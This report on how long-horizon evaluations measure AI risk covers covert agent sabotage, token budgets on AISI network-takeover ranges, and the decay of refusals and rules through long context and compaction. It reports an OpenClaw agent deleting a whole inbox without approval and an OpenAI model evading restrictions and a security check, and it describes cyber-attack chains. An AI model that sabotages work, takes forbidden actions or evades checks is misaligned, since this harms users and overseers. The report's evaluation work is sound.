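An agent inside a company could do harm through many small changes to its assigned work. It might weaken a test in one file, remove a warning in another and later approve code that the original test would have rejected. Each change might take minutes, but the plan could last for weeks. The agent would have to keep doing its ordinary job well enough to stay trusted, remember what it had already changed, and make every step look normal. If each change had an independent 95% chance of getting past reviewers, the chance of 20 changes all getting past them would be about 36%.

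Ordinary failures could make sabotage easier to hide. If agents fail more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks, as they did at OpenAI in October, a reviewer has little reason to suspect sabotage when another experiment fails. Higher reliability would make a deliberate failure stand out, but it would also lead people to check the work less often and give agents longer tasks.

Current results on long tasks provide little evidence about this threat. METR's time-horizon suite and *AgencyBench* score an agent's work against stated requirements, so an agent that met them and also planted a hidden flaw could still get full marks. METR did not assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's alignment, and a long horizon doesn't show that a model would sabotage anything. To test the capability directly, evaluators would give an agent a real project and a hidden harmful goal, let it work for days, and have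 reviewers look for the harm without knowing which runs contained it. To test propensity, they would leave out the hidden goal and look for sabotage nobody had asked for.

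## Why does the token budget decide what a cyber evaluation finds?

An expert needs about 20 hours to take over The Last Ones, a simulated company network that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to test AI agents. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed the attack until it had a budget of at least 30 million tokens. Under AISI's standard cap for shorter hacking tasks, 2.5 million tokens, every model would have failed, including those that can take over the whole network.

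### From puzzles to whole networks

In 2023, evaluators mostly tested models' hacking ability by asking questions. Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* describes a shift from multiple-choice questions to capture-the-flag puzzles, which were harder but often unrealistic. Irregular is a security company that tests models for AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in more elaborate tests. The UK's AISI moved to puzzles early. The talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* explains that the institute prioritized automated tests because it often had only a short time with an unreleased model.

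Leading models now solve many of these puzzles easily. Sperisen and three colleagues at the think tank RAND had earlier given a set of them to people with chatbots from August 2025 and up to eight hours to work. Almost nobody solved the harder ones. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code, using Sonnet and Opus 4.6, solved each of the same puzzles in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, from prompts that contained no real hacking knowledge. One agent saved time by building on what a different model had already done to the target, so evaluators need to reset targets between runs.

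A puzzle usually ends when the attacker gets past one weak point. Someone who wants to steal a company's research has to find a way in, collect passwords, work out which machines they open, gain more privileges and move from machine to machine until they reach the data. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they must combine them in the right order, back out of a dead end or fix their own errors. Irregular therefore tests single skills, sequences of steps and whole campaigns separately.

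A single exploit may give an attacker one machine, and the attacker still needs the skill to use it. An agent that can carry out the whole intrusion could give an unskilled person control of the entire network.

The number of steps also explains why the token budget matters. An agent can usually retry a failed step, but every try uses tokens. Suppose each try uses 500,000 tokens and works half the time. Completing 32 steps would then take 64 tries on average, or 32 million tokens. A cap of 10 million would allow only 20 tries, too few for 32 steps even if every try worked.

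### Results on the ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which an agent must carry out an attack of many linked steps. One range, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines on four connected networks. The agent starts with access to one of those networks, and the attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to full takeover.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts with 100 million tokens each, and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

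The newer checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial control systems, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had done so before. The earlier checkpoint never got past the range's ordinary office computers, so its failure was poor evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

Other developers' models soon caught up. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published joint results with AISI in July and updated them in August. Four publicly released models with closed weights had completed The Last Ones, and the best two did so in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, completed it in 1 of 10 attempts and averaged 17 steps. Moonshot planned to release the model's weights within days.

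Kimi K3's results also show why a test of single exploits can't replace a range. On 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker chooses. The leading US models achieved this on an average of 20. Yet Kimi K3 could complete a whole intrusion on a weakly defended network with a deliberately planted route.

*AGENTCYBERRANGE* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) provides public ranges that include eight company-like networks with 156 machines, as well as 15 real web applications with 110 flaws. Some of the networks have antivirus software or honeypots (decoys that expose intruders). GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex scaffold, did best of the six systems tested, completing 16.1% of the web application tasks and 31.7% of the tasks inside the networks. Detailed hints raised these scores to 33.0% and 46.3%, so finding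 where to attack was much of the difficulty.

The agents Liu and colleagues tested missed hidden pages, gave different results from run to run and set off honeypots. They also rewrote their attack code to get past the machines' defences and found a previously unknown flaw in ComfyUI, a popular image-generation tool. The study limited the number of steps rather than tokens, so the agents' scores can't be compared directly with AISI's.

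In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a much harder range that it had spent five months building with the security firm SpecterOps. AISI planted no route for an attacker to find. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes three separately managed Windows networks with encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated workstation for administrators and automatic protection software. The agent starts without a password and must obtain the stored, scrambled password of the research network's main administrator account.

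AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the two Astra models succeeded in all the runs they finished, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never reached the goal. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports 11 completed runs for GPT-6 Astra and 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

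GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens over 15.4 hours and cost $168. A cap of 50 million tokens would therefore have cut off at least half of its successful runs, and a cap of 2.5 million would almost certainly have cut off all of them. GPT-6 Astra's median run took longer and cost more, at 42.6 hours and $429.

One way a model can meet OpenAI's threshold for critical cyber capability is to plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. Constantin reports that AISI considers its results consistent with OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet the threshold. However, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a test on real software and hardware without planted flaws, in which GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol but didn't solve most of the medium and hard challenges. Neither model solved any in the top category.

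### How AISI varied the budget

AISI first studied the effect of budgets together with Irregular, in *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million tokens to 50 million. Models released since November 2025 made good use of budgets 10 to 50 times the usual size, while older models gained less.

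The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the tokens spent, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern continued, the model would need about 2.4 billion tokens to reach 60%. Extrapolating that far is risky, but the example shows how many more tokens the later gains require.

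In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) extended the experiment to other subjects. They ran three generations of Claude Opus and three of GPT-5 on five benchmarks in software, mathematics, medicine and general expert knowledge, with 5 to 30 million tokens per run. They also analysed earlier AISI hacking data from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag puzzles with 50 million tokens, and from five models on The Last Ones with 100 million.

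In the main experiment, the scaffold summarised earlier turns whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens, so a 200,000-token window was enough for every run. Agents could submit up to 999 answers. In half of the runs, the agent learned whether each answer was right (or, on the medical benchmark, its score), while in the other half it learned only that its answer had been saved. A separate model ended a run when the agent gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. The hacking runs used nearly the same set-up, but the agent always learned whether it had completed the task.

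McFadyen and colleagues present the results as success curves. For tasks that an agent either solves or doesn't, the curve is

*S*(*t*) = (number of runs that first succeeded within *t* tokens) / (total number of runs)

Suppose three of five runs succeed, after 3 million, 12 million and 40 million tokens. The success rate is 0% with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, 20% with 10 million and 60% with 50 million. Evaluators can calculate all three rates from runs at the largest budget, provided the agent would have worked the same way under a smaller cap. The success rate can never fall as the budget grows, because a correct answer counts even if the agent later replaces it with a wrong one.

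McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as levelled off if its slope over the last doubling of the budget was less than one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all ten models were still improving on the hacking puzzles at 50 million tokens, and three of the five were still improving on The Last Ones at 100 million.

However, the measure is very sensitive. One point per tenfold increase in budget is 0.3 points per doubling, so with five runs on each of 71 puzzles, two late successes out of 355 runs are enough to count as continued improvement. The finding shows that evaluators had not reached the models' limits, but much larger budgets might still help only a little.

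On The Last Ones, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the newest, a later checkpoint of Mythos Preview, both levelled off as the token budget grew. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached a point it couldn't get past, while Mythos Preview had completed most of the steps. AISI had expected the earlier Mythos Preview checkpoint to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens, so the budget at which performance levels off can change between versions of the same model.

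### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

Longer tasks need more tokens. AISI took 78 hacking puzzles and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared how long each takes a skilled person with the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve it. The relationship was a power law:

tokens = *k* · (human time)^*γ*

Here *k* is a constant and the exponent *γ* is between about 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a person ten times as long needs five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap may leave plenty of tokens for short tasks but end every attempt at a long one before the agent can finish.

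AISI also offers a rule of thumb of thousands of tokens for a one-minute task, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These figures rise faster than the fitted exponent implies, since with an exponent of 1 an hour-long task would need only 60 times as many tokens as a one-minute task. The exponent is probably the better guide to how token use grows, although there is a lot of variation around it.

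The token cap therefore lowers estimates of the time horizon. AISI estimates that the best models' 80% time horizon on hacking tasks rises from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million. For one recent model, the same increase in tokens raised the horizon from about 40 minutes to 4 hours.

The power law gives a rough check on how much of this the cap can explain. If models failed only because they ran out of tokens, a budget 20 times as large would extend the horizon 20-fold with an exponent of 1 and about 72-fold with an exponent of 0.7. The actual increases were six- to sevenfold, so the cap hides a good deal of ability, but the models also fail long tasks for other reasons.

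A constant cap can also make progress look slower than it is. Suppose an older model can complete one-hour tasks, a newer one can complete eight-hour tasks, and the cap allows only enough tokens for two hours' work. The measured horizon would double instead of growing eightfold. AISI found that for models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. For example, a horizon that doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget would double every 2.9 months with the larger one.

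In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' cyber time horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, measured with the smaller token cap. Three months earlier, its estimate had been 8 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. AISI knows that the cap understates what models can do, but keeps it so that results from different years remain comparable and models still fail often enough to measure a horizon.

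The exact horizons at larger budgets are uncertain. When AISI described the set of tasks, the longest took 12 hours, so an estimate of 14 hours is an extrapolation. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and for most of the full set AISI relied on experts' estimates of how long the tasks take rather than timed attempts. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even with only 2.5 million tokens. This suggests the newest models can do some long tasks with far fewer tokens than the power law would predict from older models.

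### Where more tokens made little difference

HealthBench grades models' responses to medical conversations against doctors' criteria. All six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens, and a budget of 10 million added only 0.3 points. AISI suggests that extra computing helps most when an agent can check its own work. A hacker can test an exploit, but a model answering a medical question without tools cannot check its answer in a similar way. Without feedback, models sometimes reached a good answer and then made it worse. McFadyen and colleagues warn that the grading or the scaffold might also have hidden some improvement.

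The software results at first seem to conflict. AISI says that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software benchmarks, TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. McFadyen and colleagues report much smaller gains from going beyond the usual budgets:

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Largest budget tested | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
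| SWE-Bench Pro | Software | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two comparisons start at different token budgets. Published budgets for the software benchmarks vary widely, and the table uses the highest. On TerminalBench, most of the improvement came between 1 million and 7.3 million tokens, below where the table's comparison starts. On SWE-Bench Pro, the two comparisons don't overlap.

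The 25% is also probably a relative increase rather than 25 percentage points. Models averaged about 62.5% on FrontierMath at the largest budget after gaining 11.7 points, so they started near 51% and improved by 23% in relative terms. That is close to the 22% AISI gives for mathematics and academic tasks. If the software figure is relative too, TerminalBench scores rose by about 13 points, from roughly 53% to 66%. Developers may therefore miss a lot if they stop testing software skills at 1 million tokens, but very little if they continue to 10 million.

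### Choosing and reporting a budget

Evaluators give readers more useful information when they report the success rate across all token budgets tested instead of a single score. Results at small budgets show what someone with little money could do, and results at large budgets are closer to what a government could do. If the success rate is still rising at the largest budget tested, the results give only a lower bound on the model's ability.

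To interpret the curve, readers need to know every limit that might have stopped the agent, including tokens, turns, time and money, because a plateau may only mean that the agent reached its turn limit. They also need to know how many answers it could submit and what feedback it received.

The result also depends on whether the agent spends its budget on one long run or several short ones. When McFadyen and colleagues split the same total budget among ten runs and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the average score rose by 19 points on Humanity's Last Exam but by only 3 to 6 points on the software and mathematics benchmarks. Some of the newest models did worse with the split budget. Splitting probably works poorly for intrusions too, because a new run starts without the passwords that an earlier one collected. A search for flaws in code is easier to split across runs, as Anthropic's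 thousand runs on OpenBSD showed.

AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, the point beyond which more compute doesn't help the model solve harder tasks. Evaluators can look for it by doubling the budget until the model stops solving new tasks. They have to repeat the search for new models, because a budget that was enough for an older model may be too small for a newer one. AISI is also looking for ways to predict the results of large-budget runs from smaller ones, but nobody has yet shown that these predictions are reliable enough to replace the full test.

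Irregular proposed another measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at a task, at $1 per million tokens. Four would succeed, after 12, 15, 18 and 30 million tokens, and the other six never would.

| Cap per attempt (tokens) | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0 | $100 | None |
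| 20 million | 3 | $185 | $62 |
| 50 million | 4 | $375 | $94 |
| 100 million | 4 | $675 | $169 |

As the token budget for each attempt grows, the cost per success first falls because more attempts finish, then rises because the agent uses more tokens on attempts that are already hopeless. AISI and Irregular saw this pattern on their difficult challenges. AISI recommends finding the budget with the lowest cost per success to avoid overspending.

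That budget is a good guide to what a profit-seeking criminal might do. It is less suitable for finding the limit of a model's ability, since in this example it misses one of the four successes. An intelligence agency that wants to get into a specific network may gladly pay $169 instead of $62. Evaluators could use the cheapest budget to judge who would find an attack worthwhile, and a larger one to judge whether the attack is possible.

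The larger tests are still fairly cheap per run. With its 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and always less than $60. At the average price, five runs on each of 71 puzzles would cost about $3,550 per model. Costs grow when evaluators test many models, use longer cyber ranges and repeat each attempt often enough to measure a low success rate.

### Would a real attacker do as well?

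These evaluations may overstate what an attacker could achieve, because they combine a large budget with perfect feedback. Real users of a model rarely have someone who already knows the answer to check their attempts. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting the agent submit further answers added 25.2 points when it learned whether each one was right, but only 9.3 points when it didn't.

An attacker does get a lot of feedback from the target, though, such as whether a password works or an exploit opens a machine. TerminalBench is probably the closest of the five benchmarks to hacking, since the agent works through a command line and can test what it has done. Feedback made no statistically significant difference to whether the agent eventually succeeded on that benchmark. AISI's hacking runs all had feedback, so its effect on them is unknown. Feedback would probably matter most where success is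 hard to recognise, such as when an agent has to tell real secrets from decoys.

The budgets are not especially generous. METR's rule of budgeting at least twice the cost of human labour would allow at least $4,000 for a 20-hour intrusion. 100 million tokens cost about $230 at the average price per token in GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy. A serious attacker could afford far more than AISI allowed, and could also use a better scaffold or have a skilled person guide the agent.

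The lack of defenders is a bigger problem. On The Last Ones, an agent could fail any number of times without anyone responding, so mistakes only used up tokens. In a monitored network, mistakes could also lead to its discovery. Suppose each million tokens of activity carried a 2% chance that a defender would notice the agent and shut it out. The agent would have a 55% chance of still being inside after 30 million tokens, but only a 23% chance after 73 million. The risk would depend on what the agent did, since it can use many tokens thinking without touching the network. Even so, a larger budget would help less than the success curves suggest, especially for agents that rely on repeated guesses.

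Zero Energy addresses only part of this objection. It had automatic protection software but no people or AI systems responding to alerts. AISI also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings let the agent reach protected services without first breaking into the machines meant to block access. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. Zorz also notes that AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer could not expect the same help. A thief with stolen weights, or a user of an open model with weak safeguards, would face fewer such obstacles.

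The results are therefore strong evidence that current models can take over small networks when nobody is responding, and much weaker evidence about well-monitored ones. Sperisen and colleagues argue that evaluations now need active defenders, even though they make tests more expensive and the results dependent on their skill. Such tests could plot success against the number of alerts the agent sets off as well as the number of tokens it uses. An agent that needs 70 million tokens but raises no alarms may be more dangerous than one that finishes in 20 million but alerts the security team in the first hour.

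## Do instructions and refusals hold over a long run?

An agent that uses 70 million tokens on a task may read its rules in the first thousand. Suppose its user begins by telling it not to delete any backups. A capability evaluation can show whether the agent is able to delete them, but only a long propensity evaluation can show whether it will still obey the rule days later, when the disk is full.

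A long run can lead an agent to break a rule in at least three ways. The rule may still be in the context but affect the model less as other text accumulates. Compaction may have removed the rule from the context. Or the model may work around the rule because it blocks the goal. Repeating the rule can help in the first two cases but may do little in the third.

### When the rule is still in the context

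*When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar et al., 2025) tested how context length affects the refusals that models learn in training. It used AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks that an agent carries out with simulated tools, along with harmless counterparts. It used the versions with step-by-step instructions so that the tasks themselves wouldn't be too hard, and added as much as 200,000 tokens of padding, such as random tokens, fiction or Wikipedia articles.

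The effect of longer context on refusals varied by model. With random padding after the task, GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell, but the size of the drop is unclear because the paper reports a final rate of about 10% in its abstract and a halving in its results section. GPT-5's refusal rate stayed high.

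GPT-4.1 nano refused more often but did not become safer in any useful sense. Its score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals. Grok 4 Fast refused less but could no longer complete even the harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. The worrying case is a model that stays capable while its refusals weaken. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed a mild version of this, refusing slightly less and scoring higher on harmful tasks with up to 50,000 tokens of padding.

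A long context can also hide what the user is asking for. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 100 harmful requests placed inside long passages from books, either whole or in pieces that the model had to combine. The final question was neutral. The paper measured how often the answer did not fully carry out the request.

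| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| In pieces | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Most of the drop came from splitting up the request. Adding text lowered the average by another 13 points, almost all of them by 16,000 tokens. Models differed widely. When requests were split, GPT-oss-120b fell from 91% without added text to 40% at 64,000 tokens, while GPT-5.2 fell only from 85% to 78%. Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 8% to 22%, perhaps partly because a muddled or incomplete answer counts as safe.

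The models could usually work out what the pieces meant. When the researchers split up harmless requests in the same way, GPT-oss-20b reconstructed them at least 95% of the time at every length. More reasoning made refusals more reliable. At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b gave safe answers 12% of the time at low reasoning effort and 63% at high effort. To find where refusals fail, evaluators may need to test models at low reasoning effort, rather than the high effort they usually use to find the limit of a model's abilities.

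Users and operators also set their own rules, which models have not been specifically trained to follow. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested 12 models on such rules in 4,416 trials. Early in a scripted debugging session, the model read a file with eight formatting rules. Three required something, such as an incident number in every reply, and five banned something, such as bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns of ordinary work, the user asked for a detailed report.

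Mistral Large 3 followed the rule against bullet points in 73% of reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25, but included the incident number every time. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60% to 10%. Gemma 4 31B followed all eight rules almost perfectly at every length. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini broke at least one rule in nearly every trial, even at turn 5, so an evaluator who tested them only at turn 25 might have wrongly blamed the length of the conversation.

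Gamage concludes that prohibitions fade while positive instructions persist. The results support a narrower claim, because most of the decline came from the rule against bullet points and, in Mistral's case, a rule against code blocks. Mistral still obeyed a ban on the word "however" in every report at turn 25. Qwen often failed to follow a positive instruction, omitting a required closing phrase from the start of the run.

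Another possible explanation is that the models were copying their own earlier replies. Each reply with an incident number gave the model an example of following that rule, and each reply with bullet points gave it an example of breaking the rule against them, much as in many-shot steering. Gamage thinks that declining attention to the original rules matters more, but acknowledges that the experiment can't fully separate the two effects. The experiment also doesn't show whether a rule such as "never reveal a password" would fade at the same rate.

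The contexts in this experiment reached only about 35,000 tokens, a small fraction of current windows. Gamage recommends repeating prohibitions before a model's compliance usually drops below half, which would mean about every seven turns for Qwen 3.5 and every ten for Mistral. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that many agents strayed from their goals under pressure from the context, although most of the models did extremely well on single-turn benchmarks.

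### When compaction removes the rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. In a post that Willison reproduces, Yue explains that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the agent lost her instruction in the process. It kept going despite several messages telling it to stop. According to Fortune (2026), it deleted the entire inbox, and Yue had to run to the computer to stop it.

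*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this kind of failure in June 2026 with seven models and nine rules. Each session began with a rule in the conversation, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. After some ordinary work, the software replaced the conversation history with a summary, and the user asked for something that would break the rule. A program then checked whether the agent's next action broke the rule.

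No agent broke a rule when the full history was in context. After one compaction, agents broke the rules in 30% of runs, compared with 47% when nobody had stated a rule. The rate was 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K2.5, 19% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for GLM-5.1.

The violations depended on whether the summary kept the rule. A separate model judged 405 compacted histories, some of which contained text intended to push the rule out, and found the rule missing from 315 of them (78%). Agents broke the rule in 38% of those 315 runs and in none of the 90 where the summary kept it.

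Whether an agent follows its rules can depend more on the model that writes the summary than on the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of runs when it wrote its own summaries and in 53% when DeepSeek wrote them. Each rate comes from only 15 runs, but the gap is large. An evaluator who tests an agent with one summariser may therefore learn little about how it would behave with another.

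Compaction mostly affected rules that models would not follow unless instructed to. Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company policies, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for widely shared safety norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number. A benchmark that tests only those safety norms would miss most of the increase in violations.

Chen's rates are poor estimates for real products, because the summaries were deliberately very short. As the summaries' word limit fell from 300 to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%. The histories were also short. In one comparison, the uncompressed "long" history had only 5,900 tokens.

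In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found similar losses in much longer histories. They first recreated the inbox incident with GPT-oss-120b, compacting the history once it passed 100,000 tokens. Across 100 sessions, the agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the instruction in 75 sessions, and 28 of those (37%) ended in unauthorised deletions, almost the same rate as the 38% in Chen's experiment.

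When the user repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of the 100 sessions. The summary had often changed the task from suggesting which emails to delete to deleting them, and repeating the instruction did not always correct this.

The researchers then planted 15 different instructions in histories of about 100,000 tokens, covering chat, tool use and online research. The compaction methods kept 17% of them on average, compared with as high as about 90% in tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens. Instructions near the end of the history generally survived more often, and so did those the user had labelled as important. With one summarising prompt, the label raised survival from 9% to 22%. The methods kept somewhat more of the instructions that real users had written into software requests, but no method kept more than 28.6%.

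These results make the case for longer windows less clear. A larger window lets an agent go longer before compaction, but each summary then has to cover more text, and Wang and colleagues found that rules survive less often in summaries of longer text. A smaller window leads to more compactions, and even if each one kept a rule 90% of the time, the rule would have only about a 35% chance of surviving ten. In Chen's test of repeated compaction, violations rose from 0% to 78% over four rounds. Wang and colleagues measured single compactions, so their results don't show which window size would be safer over a whole run.

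Keeping rules out of the summary works much better. Chen had the software store each rule separately and put it back word for word after every compaction, which reduced violations to zero for all seven models. The stored rule took up about 47 tokens. This method didn't make the agents overcautious, since they completed 99% of permitted actions, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history. Placing the rule in a system message that the software never compacts worked equally well, but users and outside documents usually can't add to that message.

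Someone still has to identify which sentences are rules. Wang and colleagues used a small model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list. The list captured 90–95% of the planted instructions. On questions with two possible answers, using the list raised the share of answers that followed the instruction from about 54%, close to guessing, to 93–96%. However, the small model reads only what the user writes, so it would miss a policy that the agent found in a company document. The agent also can't tell from a stored rule whether a later message cancelling it is genuine. Chen concludes that checking this requires a trusted channel outside the text that the model reads.

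Software can enforce some rules. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a system that stores an obstacle's position outside the conversation and checks a robot arm's planned route before the arm moves. The rule then holds whether or not the model recalls it, as long as the model can't bypass the software.

### When the model treats a limit as an obstacle

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model that did find ways around such limits. OpenAI had trained it to work alone for very long periods, and it had disproved a well-known geometry conjecture two months earlier. During limited internal use, it behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access.

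Earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying. In one case, the user told it to share its results only inside the company, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on were to post results publicly. The model followed the benchmark's instructions and spent about an hour finding a way past the restriction that should have prevented this. In another case, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem and continued after a security check blocked its first attempt. It said openly, both in its comments to the user and in its written reasoning, that it was evading the check.

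The first incident would not have appeared in a test that ended after half an hour. Earlier models gave up before getting past the restriction, so part of their apparent safety came from a lack of persistence. Developers train agents to persist because long tasks require it, and that training can make a previously adequate restriction too weak.

OpenAI built new adversarial evaluations from the incidents and found that improving performance on them also led to safer behaviour in actual use. It found that its models were worse at remembering instructions over long runs, and that training the new model to remember them kept it aligned for longer. This suggests that some of what looked like determination to get around limits was forgetting, though OpenAI published no figures showing how much.

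The company also added a monitor that reads the whole run, because actions that are acceptable individually can add up to something the user would never have approved. The monitor can pause the agent and alert the user. OpenAI then replayed a small number of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low-severity. In one of these, the model explored other computers on the company's network without a good reason.

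OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention over the next several weeks. This is encouraging but hard for outsiders to assess, because the company does not say how many runs it monitored or how often the model misbehaved before and after the changes. It also introduced several safeguards together, so their separate effects are unknown.

### Long conversations with people

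Length can also weaken safeguards in ordinary conversations. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, alleged in a lawsuit that ChatGPT had assisted him. OpenAI told reporters that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that in long ones "parts of the model's safety training may degrade", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Admits Safety Controls ‘Degrade,’ As Wrongful Death Lawsuit Grabs Headlines*. The company listed long conversations among the problems it was working to fix.

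OpenAI has since reported progress. heise online's *ChatGPT* cites the company's October 2025 figure of 95% reliability in longer conversations, where reliability means responding as OpenAI's guidelines require. The company also created new test sets for emotional dependence and for users who show signs of delusions, psychosis or mania. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports that safe responses in difficult long conversations improved by 50% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16% in cases involving harm to others. It doesn't give the starting rates, so the remaining failure rate is unclear.

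As part of that update, a separate model writes short notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in later conversations when a serious concern arises. Compaction can lose information that matters for safety, but a summary can preserve that information if someone designs it to.

Outside researchers have found that open models give far fewer safe replies as an adversarial conversation goes on. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful request. Three models gave safe first replies 85–100% of the time, but the rate fell to 38–61% by the sixth reply and 15–44% by the fifty-first. The study used only two harmful requests and one automated judge, so the exact rates may not generalise.

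The simulated user was also applying pressure, so the decline doesn't prove that length was responsible. Salmani and Lewis found that the user's messages generally became less harmful as the conversation went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse, which suggests the accumulated history mattered. But the user may still be pursuing the original request in messages that look harmless to a judge. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of length on the accuracy of answers to factual questions also depended on how the researchers structured the conversation.

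A model can also cause harm by agreeing with someone too readily. *SPINE* (2026) had a simulated user defend a mistaken claim for up to 25 turns, and every model tested gave in more often as the conversation went on. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) studied a more dangerous version of the problem by simulating 16-turn conversations with increasingly distressed users. Some of these users also held delusional beliefs, such as that the chatbot was a god.

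Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 endorsed the user's delusion in fewer than 5% of turns. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 41%, and three smaller open models in 53–61%. In matched conversations with the same level of distress but no delusion, every model stayed below 6%. The open models could still recognise that the user was distressed, but were much less likely to direct a deluded user towards help. The models failed because they gradually accepted the user's premises, not because they expressed sympathy.

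Because the conversations were matched, this is good evidence that delusions cause the failure. It is weaker evidence about the effect of length, because every conversation had 16 turns and real users may talk to a chatbot for months. To measure that effect, researchers would need to introduce the same warning sign after different amounts of earlier conversation.

### How to test whether a rule holds

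The same approach works for agents. An evaluator can give the agent a rule, let the context grow, compact the context, and then give the agent a reason to break the rule. In the backup example, the agent might work on a software upgrade until the disk fills up and deleting the backups becomes the quickest way to finish. The agent should also have an acceptable alternative, such as asking the user for more space, so that it can obey the rule without failing the task.

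Comparing several versions of the test shows why an agent broke the rule:

| Version | What it shows |
|---|---|
| Short history with the rule | Whether the agent follows the rule at all |
| Long history without the rule | How often it would take the forbidden action anyway |
| Long history with the rule | Whether length weakens the rule |
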